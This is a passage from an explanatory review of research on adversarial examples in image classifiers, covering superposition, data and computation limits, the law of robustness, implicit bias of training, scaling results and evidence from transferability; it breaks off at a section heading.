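Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to patterns in the training images. Another explanation is that they arise from the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer may represent more properties of the input than it has units. The representations of these properties then overlap, so a slight change to many properties can have the same effect as a large change to one. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they first proposed it to explain why many units respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) connected it to adversarial examples.

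### Features as directions

A layer's activations are the numbers that its units output for a particular input. If there are m units, the activations form a list h, which is a point in m-dimensional space. The explanation assumes that each property the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, corresponds to a direction in this space. Such a property is called a feature. (For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a function of the image itself, whether or not a network represents it.) If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ. When every direction has length 1, the reading is

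$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's own strength, and the rest is interference from other active features. Two features don't interfere if their directions are at right angles, because the overlap vⱼ·vᵢ is then zero. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to one another.

Exceeding that limit does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose a single unit has to represent two features, and each is independently present in 1% of images. The unit can output a positive number for one and a negative number for the other. These numbers cancel only when both features are present, which happens in one image in 10,000. Spaces with more dimensions can fit many more features, because they contain a huge number of directions that are almost at right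 angles to each other. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.1. The network can also filter out weak interference by adding a negative constant, called a bias, to the reading, so that a ReLU outputs zero.

An attacker can get past this filter. Suppose that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. If two of them are fully active in a normal image, the interference is 0.2, and a bias of −0.2 removes it. If an attacker instead raises all 100 by 0.05, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The bias removes only 0.2 of this, leaving a reading of 0.3 even though the target feature is absent from the image. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the reading by only 0.05. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, with features in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights.

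How much interference helps the attacker depends on the norm used to limit the change. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, raising the target directly adds only 0.05, while interference adds 0.5. If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, raising 100 features by 0.05 each uses a length of 0.5, and a change of that length to the target alone would also add 0.5. The best attack of the same length combines the two and adds about 0.71.

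### Small networks with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues built small networks whose features they had chosen. Each input x is a list of n features, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

When features were usually present, the network represented only the m most important ones. As they became sparser, it represented more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements.

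Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but superposition makes them more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is small. Each extra nonzero weight lets an attacker change the output through another input. Unlimited training data wouldn't necessarily remove these weights, because superposition can still be the best solution when features are sparse. Tanay and Griffin instead attribute the vulnerability to overfitting.

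Elhage and colleagues attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as an average input. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse inputs, where the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time and so have no gradient. Instead, they used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature, then chose the most damaging of these attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

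Overlap between feature directions should make a network easier to attack. If n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps with any one of them, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to n/m. The largest squared change that an attack of fixed Euclidean length can make to the reading of a feature before the ReLU is therefore n/m times what it would be without overlaps.

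Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. They briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks that each had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, and varied the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. They measured the number of features per dimension by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions and dividing by the number of hidden units. A learned feature has a length of about 1, so the sum approximates the number of features learned. Sparser features produced more superposition, and more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial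 examples. Vulnerability dipped only where the features formed opposite pairs.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which each network is tested. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should hide the effect instead of creating it, because sparser inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where they block small perturbations. For a cleaner comparison, they trained a second set of networks on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs, since this adversarial training can change superposition while the sparsity stays the same. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than the ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

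The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of the feature directions are less vulnerable than others. These networks do not classify inputs, so "vulnerability" here means the increase in reconstruction error that an attack causes, not a wrong label.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

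Gorton and Lewis then compared versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions in a long list. Its reconstruction error should be higher when the activations contain more overlapping features. The error was lower for the more robust versions, whether the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time.

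They took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. Another possible cause is that adversarial training makes the activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to rebuild whether or not their features overlap.

They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the last of the layers they tested, the average rose from 126 for normal images to 351 for images altered with PGD, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. But it rose only to 128 for images altered with the one-step gradient sign method.

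If superposition were the main cause, it could explain why perturbations look like noise, because they would push on many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It could also explain why robust networks lose accuracy, because they would represent fewer features. But Ilyas and colleagues' account also predicts a loss of accuracy, so that loss isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. In the ResNet18 experiments, Gorton and Lewis changed robustness and looked for an effect on superposition. They had no way to do the opposite, changing superposition in an ordinary trained network and measuring robustness.

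### Deriving the perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead of reconstruction. Each input in their artificial task contains pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m numbers with a weight matrix W and computes a score for each class c by projecting the result onto a direction w_c. Because a sum determines the correct label, the researchers could recalculate the label after every perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct label did not.

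To move an input from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise t's score relative to s's. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

$$(w_t-w_s)\cdot W\delta .$$

For a fixed Euclidean length, this quantity is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). The strongest attack of that length therefore changes each input value in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction and w_t − w_s.

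Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and class 3 has (1, −1)/√2. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 changes most, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target, and this change produces half of the shift in the gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2. If class 3 had the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the evidence for it.

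The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula. Their average cosine similarity to the formula's direction, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about zero. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula gives the best direction for any linear network of this design, including one whose features don't overlap. PGD follows the gradient of the score gap, which is exactly this direction.

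The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial examples at any budget tested. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell:

| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
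| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone can't explain the fall in robustness, since the network with 20 classes in five dimensions was more robust than the one with 8 classes in two dimensions.

The same geometry could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent of one another, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for each class tended to appear with evidence for one partner class, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and evidence for neighbouring classes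 tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In these networks, correlations in the data were enough to make attacks transfer.

### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer, with two to ten dimensions, just before the final step, so that all the information about the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to pass through it. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, which the attack pushes by design.

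In one example, a perturbation that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The average correlation between the predicted and actual pattern fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

The narrowest design itself partly causes a high correlation. It has only two dimensions, so all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, and an attack that raises one score must also change the others in a pattern set by the overlaps.

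Widening the narrow layer raised robust accuracy only slightly, although it should have raised it much more if overlaps between classes were the main weakness of these networks. The average overlap fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on normal images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The wider network was slightly less robust when counting only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack. It still classified about 15% of them correctly under attack, compared with 20% for the narrower network.

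Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with the wider layer. The figures also show that overlaps between classes in the final layer explain little of how vulnerable these transformers are. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but the experiment didn't control that overlap.

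Another experiment removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but as the penalty grew, the number needed to capture 95% of its variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This sign of superposition can therefore appear without a deliberately narrow layer, but it was weak at the lowest penalty, which the researchers used in their other experiments.

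The explanation of transfer also has an exception among image classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on 14 million images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, the class directions were almost evenly spaced, and their order differed between training runs. A shared arrangement of classes in the last layer therefore can't explain why attacks transfer between such accurate networks.

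Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it. Attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with enough dimensions to represent its features separately, that weakness may be something other than superposition.

### Neurons with one main job

The explanation also works only if real networks contain enough superposition to matter, and work from late 2026 has cast doubt on some of the original evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons (the hidden units in a transformer's processing blocks) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic,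 Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

A network can have superposition even if each of its neurons responds to only one feature. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features, from superposition, in which there are more features than dimensions. In a transformer, the neurons add their outputs to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which usually has fewer dimensions than a block has neurons. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer has 1,536 neurons in each block and 384 dimensions in its residual stream. Even if each neuron responded to only one feature, at most 384 of a block's 1,536 output directions could be at right angles to one another.

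In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) similarly argue that even perfectly identified features would interfere, because the network has to write and read them through a space with too few dimensions.

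Studies of neurons also tend to focus on strong activations, whereas the attack in the earlier example relies on many weak ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Superposition also predicts that weak activations do little harm on normal inputs, so this result doesn't count against it. An attacker combines weak activations in ways that normal inputs don't. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest.

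Cammarata's findings about InceptionV1 are a more serious challenge. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the image classifier that mistook the panda for a gibbon, and its confusing later layers had helped persuade researchers that superposition was common. Cammarata now attributes the confusion mainly to the network's design. With a changed design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated features together as the toy networks do when they have too few dimensions.

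If this holds for image classifiers in general, superposition among their neurons is probably too rare to be the main cause of adversarial examples. One way to test this is to train the original and modified versions of InceptionV1 on the same images. If superposition makes the original fragile, the modified version, which has interpretable neurons, should withstand larger perturbations.

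## The explanation from too little data and too small a model

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier of photographs exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why no known learning algorithm had produced one:

1. There is no robust classifier.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
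4. Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

The inevitability theorems support the first reason when the data are spread out. The other three reasons assume that a robust classifier exists and that training doesn't find it. A network may also be too small to have any parameter settings that make it both accurate and robust.

### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples a learner needs in a simple model. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise in each entry can be much larger, with standard deviation σ up to a constant times d^¼.

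A single labelled example is enough for accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, which then misclassifies at most 1% of new points. Robustness takes more examples. If an attacker can move every entry by ε, the number n that a learner needs lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

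Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Below the lower limit, no algorithm of any kind does much better than guessing under attack.

For example, let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 5. A classifier built from one example is more than 99.9% accurate, but its weights are mostly noise. Moving every entry of the input by 0.5 in the worst direction shifts the score by about 20,000, twice the average score, so the attack nearly always succeeds. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from the weights, so the same attack shifts the score by about 7,500 and fails on more than 99% of points.

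The lower limit applies to every algorithm because the attacker can use the training data too. The attacker estimates θ from the examples and shifts each new point by that estimate towards the other class. After this shift, the two classes look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. When there are few examples, the best estimate of θ has small entries, so the shift fits within the attacker's budget. One perturbation per class works against every algorithm, which may also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

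The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every input value is 1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even for a robust classifier. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a network with a built-in thresholding step needed fewer training examples to become robust on them. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

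Their CIFAR-10 results also suggest a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images its ordinary accuracy was 87% and its robust accuracy only 47%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, robust accuracy kept improving with more training data well after ordinary accuracy had stopped.

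Bubeck and colleagues doubted that data were the main obstacle. A factor of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for photographs with 150,528 values, which is large but not prohibitive. They also proved, more generally, that if a robust classifier is among N candidates, a learner can find one almost as good from roughly log N examples by attacking every candidate and keeping the one with the fewest errors. Even 2^d candidates require only about d examples, but nobody could test that many candidates, so the obstacle may be computation.

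### Tasks that are hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues showed that this can happen by constructing a task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. They started with a bell-shaped cloud of points and hid a few random directions in it. The two classes are far apart along these directions, but their averages, variances and many higher statistics match those of the bell curve. An additional coordinate encodes the label as a small difference in value. An ordinary learner can use that coordinate alone, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change, so a robust learner has to find the hidden directions.

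They proved that this takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that learns only from statistical queries, which are requests for the approximate average of some quantity over the data. Most common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction to statistical queries. In its task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator based on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart, and a classifier exists that withstands very large perturbations. Without the primes, no efficient learner can do much better than chance under attack, unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false.

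The coordinate that reveals the label is a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. These proofs therefore show how such a feature can make accuracy easy to achieve even when robustness is computationally infeasible. They do not show that the same is true of photographs. In the constructed tasks, efficient learners get no useful robustness, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 achieves robust accuracy well above chance.

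### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argued that networks may also be too small. They measured how steep a model is by its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), which is the most that the output can change per unit of Euclidean change in the input. For a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they proved that

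$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The symbol ≳ hides logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but the model's steepness is then around √d. Keeping the steepness constant takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. The result relies on three assumptions:

- A small change to the parameters changes the output only slightly, and no parameter is astronomically large.
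- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, so any function that is not steep is nearly constant over most of them. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies.
- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict, and the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise should allow.

The proof is a counting argument. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most inputs, so it can match a random mix of labels only by luck. The chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the data.

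MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. But digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a prediction of roughly 1 million to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The jump came at fewer parameters than the law predicts, although the prediction is closer than the old rule of one parameter per example.

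For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million images with 200,000 values each, reduced the dimension by about two orders of magnitude, and multiplied the two numbers to get 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers had trained robustly on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and its outcome depends on the dimension chosen. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would give 560 million parameters, within the range researchers had already reached.

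Later work has changed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that about n parameters may be enough for some data that do not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the original bound for a family of distributions with more frequent extreme values, but only under an additional condition on the model's capacity. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

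### Why training can miss a robust network

A network as large as the law requires may still be fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). Their training inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. A robust network exists for these inputs, with one unit per example that responds only near that example. Changing this network's answer takes a perturbation proportional to √d.

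Training leads to a different kind of network. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies all the training examples correctly, gradient flow moves it towards one that meets the basic conditions for fitting them with the smallest possible parameters. Every such network has adversarial perturbations with a length of about √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. If m grows in proportion to d, this length stays constant while the inputs get longer.

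The perturbation is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It therefore works on every training example and transfers between all the networks that this training could produce. The proof assumes that the data has fewer examples than dimensions, but in experiments the same perturbation misled networks on almost all the examples in much larger datasets.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test points drawn from well-separated clusters. Training makes the network accurate on these points but fragile, however many units it has.

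Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, found that the weights of each hidden unit in such a network converge to an average of all the cluster centres in a class, although a separate unit for each cluster would be more robust. For example, if there are ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with centres of length √3072 at right angles to one another, a push of length 17.5 against the averages changes the network's answer at a cluster's centre, even though the midpoint between that centre and one from the other class is 39 away.

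Finer labels prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that training the network to predict the cluster, not just the class, gives nearly the best possible robustness. They also divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, and found that networks trained with all ten labels resisted attacks on this two-way task better than networks trained with only the two group labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already use ten labels, and their robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit is still about zero. Averaging across labelled classes therefore can't be the main reason for their vulnerability, although a network might also average within a class, such as over different kinds of cat.

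The bias depends on the details of training. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version, and gradient flow then finds a robust network for clustered data. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, adversarial training leads gradient descent towards the classifier with the largest robust margin.

Even when gradient descent has a favourable bias, the bias can act too slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a two-unit network trained on two points. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, but the gap shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the gap that remains after a million steps would take about a trillion steps.

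### Gains from more data, and a predicted ceiling

More training data has raised robust accuracy, as we would expect if too little data is part of the problem. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled images reached 59.53%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. By 2023, networks trained on millions of computer-generated images had passed 70%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a network trained with 300 million generated images that reached 73.71%, a record at the time, with an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%.

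Another of their networks was trained only on generated images and reached 71.7%. The image generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so they added no new photographs. Earlier training had evidently left some useful information in the original photographs unused. This fits Bubeck and colleagues' view that missing information is not the main obstacle.

The results for network size are more mixed. A network with 267 million parameters set the earlier record of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing budget to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images and got 71.59%, so the older network was too large for its budget.

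To predict the effect of further growth, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images of a fixed quality, they fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Even with unlimited, perfect training images, the fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹. A prediction this far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and a better training method or network design would change the curve.

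Three members of the research team then classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, to check whether the network was the source of these errors. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. With the 727 images removed, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

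A change of 8/255 can alter what a small image shows, so the benchmark counts some correct answers as errors. This explains only part of the network's shortfall, since a gap of 17 points remains on the images that kept their labels. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people who knew the research. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figure does not measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

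Robust accuracy on RobustBench also covers only some kinds of change. The leaderboard tests L-infinity and L2 perturbations with AutoAttack, accepts stronger results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and separately tests common corruptions such as noise and blur. It does not rank networks on adversarial rotations, large colour shifts, unlimited changes to a few pixels, or stickers on a real object, so the 73.71% figure does not directly measure robustness to any of these.

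## Does the cause lie in the data or in the network?

Several of the explanations can be true at once, because they describe different parts of one process. In Ilyas and colleagues' model of two bell-shaped clouds, the narrow direction is a non-robust feature of the data. A classifier that gives this feature a large weight has a tilted boundary, as Tanay and Griffin describe, and a small push along the narrow direction changes its score a lot, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe. If the network stores the feature in too few dimensions, interference can add to the effect. A shortage of data may explain why training produced this classifier instead of a robust one.

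The explanations conflict over whether a perturbation towards "cat" contains any information about cats. If it does, other networks trained on photographs of cats should respond to it too. Otherwise, it exploits an accident of one training run. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a classifier that gives a large weight to a feature that predicts nothing about natural images, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer by changing that feature slightly. Better training could remove such accidents, but it would not remove fragile patterns that help to predict the label.

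Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, blame the way people train networks. They take human vision as evidence that a robust classifier exists. Because a large enough network can in theory approximate any reasonable function, they conclude that training fails to find that classifier. This doesn't settle whether the cause lies in the data or in the network, because training could fail by learning either useful but fragile patterns or accidental ones. The approximation theorems also don't guarantee that a network of practical size is large enough.

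### What transfer shows

Transfer is the main evidence that perturbations use something in the data, because an accident of one training run shouldn't mislead a network from another run. But how often adversarial examples transfer also depends on the size of the perturbations. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries along adversarial directions. On average, an image was 1.64 from the boundary, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. The attack's perturbations had length 5, which took them far beyond both boundaries. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the boundaries were 0.63 apart, and the perturbations were still long enough to cross both.

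The same paper produced adversarial examples without attacking any particular model. It moved each 3 and 7 in MNIST a distance of 4 in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other. A faint "ghost" of another digit appears in some of the altered images, but the correct label remains obvious.

| Model | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
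|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

These perturbations contain information about the wrong class by construction, and they mislead four kinds of model. The method also worked against models that use descriptions of Android apps to classify them as malware or harmless. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 yes-or-no properties in each description lowered a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

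Models can also be vulnerable without sharing their adversarial examples. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel predicted the label alone, so the linear model ignored them, but the quadratic model could multiply them to predict the label perfectly. Both models were still easy to mislead, but the perturbations that misled one didn't mislead the other. The pixel pattern was a real property of the data, so a failure to transfer doesn't prove that an adversarial example exploits an accident of the model.

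Transfer doesn't prove that the cause lies in the data, because networks can share more than their data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied programs that detect AI-generated or manipulated media. Transfer depended on whether two detectors shared a backbone (the main network inside each detector), pretraining or training data. The backbone mattered more for one attack, and pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between some closely related image networks, such as a smaller and a larger DenseNet.

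Adversarially trained networks make the evidence harder to interpret. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples made against robust networks misled ordinary networks of other designs more often than examples made against ordinary networks did. *Defense That Attacks* also found that examples made against robust networks transfer better, and suggested that this is because robust networks rely on the visible object instead of narrow textures or background. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer between ordinary networks but stronger transfer between robust ones, even when their designs differed.

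Transfer shows that two networks have something in common, but not that the shared pattern is invisible to people or especially fragile. If transfer came only from the most fragile patterns, robust networks should share fewer adversarial examples, because adversarial training makes them rely less on such patterns.

### Adversarial examples that mislead only one network

Nakkiran tried to make adversarial examples that contain no information about the target class. Ordinary PGD doesn't guarantee this. Goh found that its perturbations can contain faint traces of visible features.

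He trained one ResNet18 to attack and ten more from different random starting points, all on CIFAR-10. He then changed the PGD step to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t-\alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^t,y_{\text{target}})+\tfrac1{10}\textstyle\sum_i\nabla_x L(f_i,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The first gradient moves the attacked network f towards the wrong class. The second keeps the other ten networks, fᵢ, on the correct label y. A pattern that all the networks associate with the target class lowers the first loss but raises the second, so the search favours changes that affect only f.

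Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that he had not used in the search. He also used them in the fixed-label version of the relabelling experiment.

| Perturbation | Misleads the attacked network | Misleads a new network | True labels after relabelled training | Shifted labels after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
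| L-infinity, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often the retrained network gave normal test images their true label and how often it gave them the next label on the list. After training on Nakkiran's images, it usually gave the next label, so it had learned from the visible objects and their wrong labels. It had learned nothing useful about the target classes from the perturbations.

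The method worked on almost every CIFAR-10 image, so nearly all of them have adversarial examples of this kind within the budget. Both kinds exist, but PGD evidently finds the transferable kind more often. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that a new network also couldn't learn from the perturbations that didn't transfer. They took this as further evidence that transfer comes from predictive patterns. They argued that an attacker could still use those patterns even if the accidents were removed.

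Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, contains no fragile predictive patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its classification of almost every test image. Its decision boundary had bent to fit the wrong labels, much as the boundary of Tanay and Griffin's SVM did when it was fitted to images of noise. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

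### How often ordinary attacks find each kind

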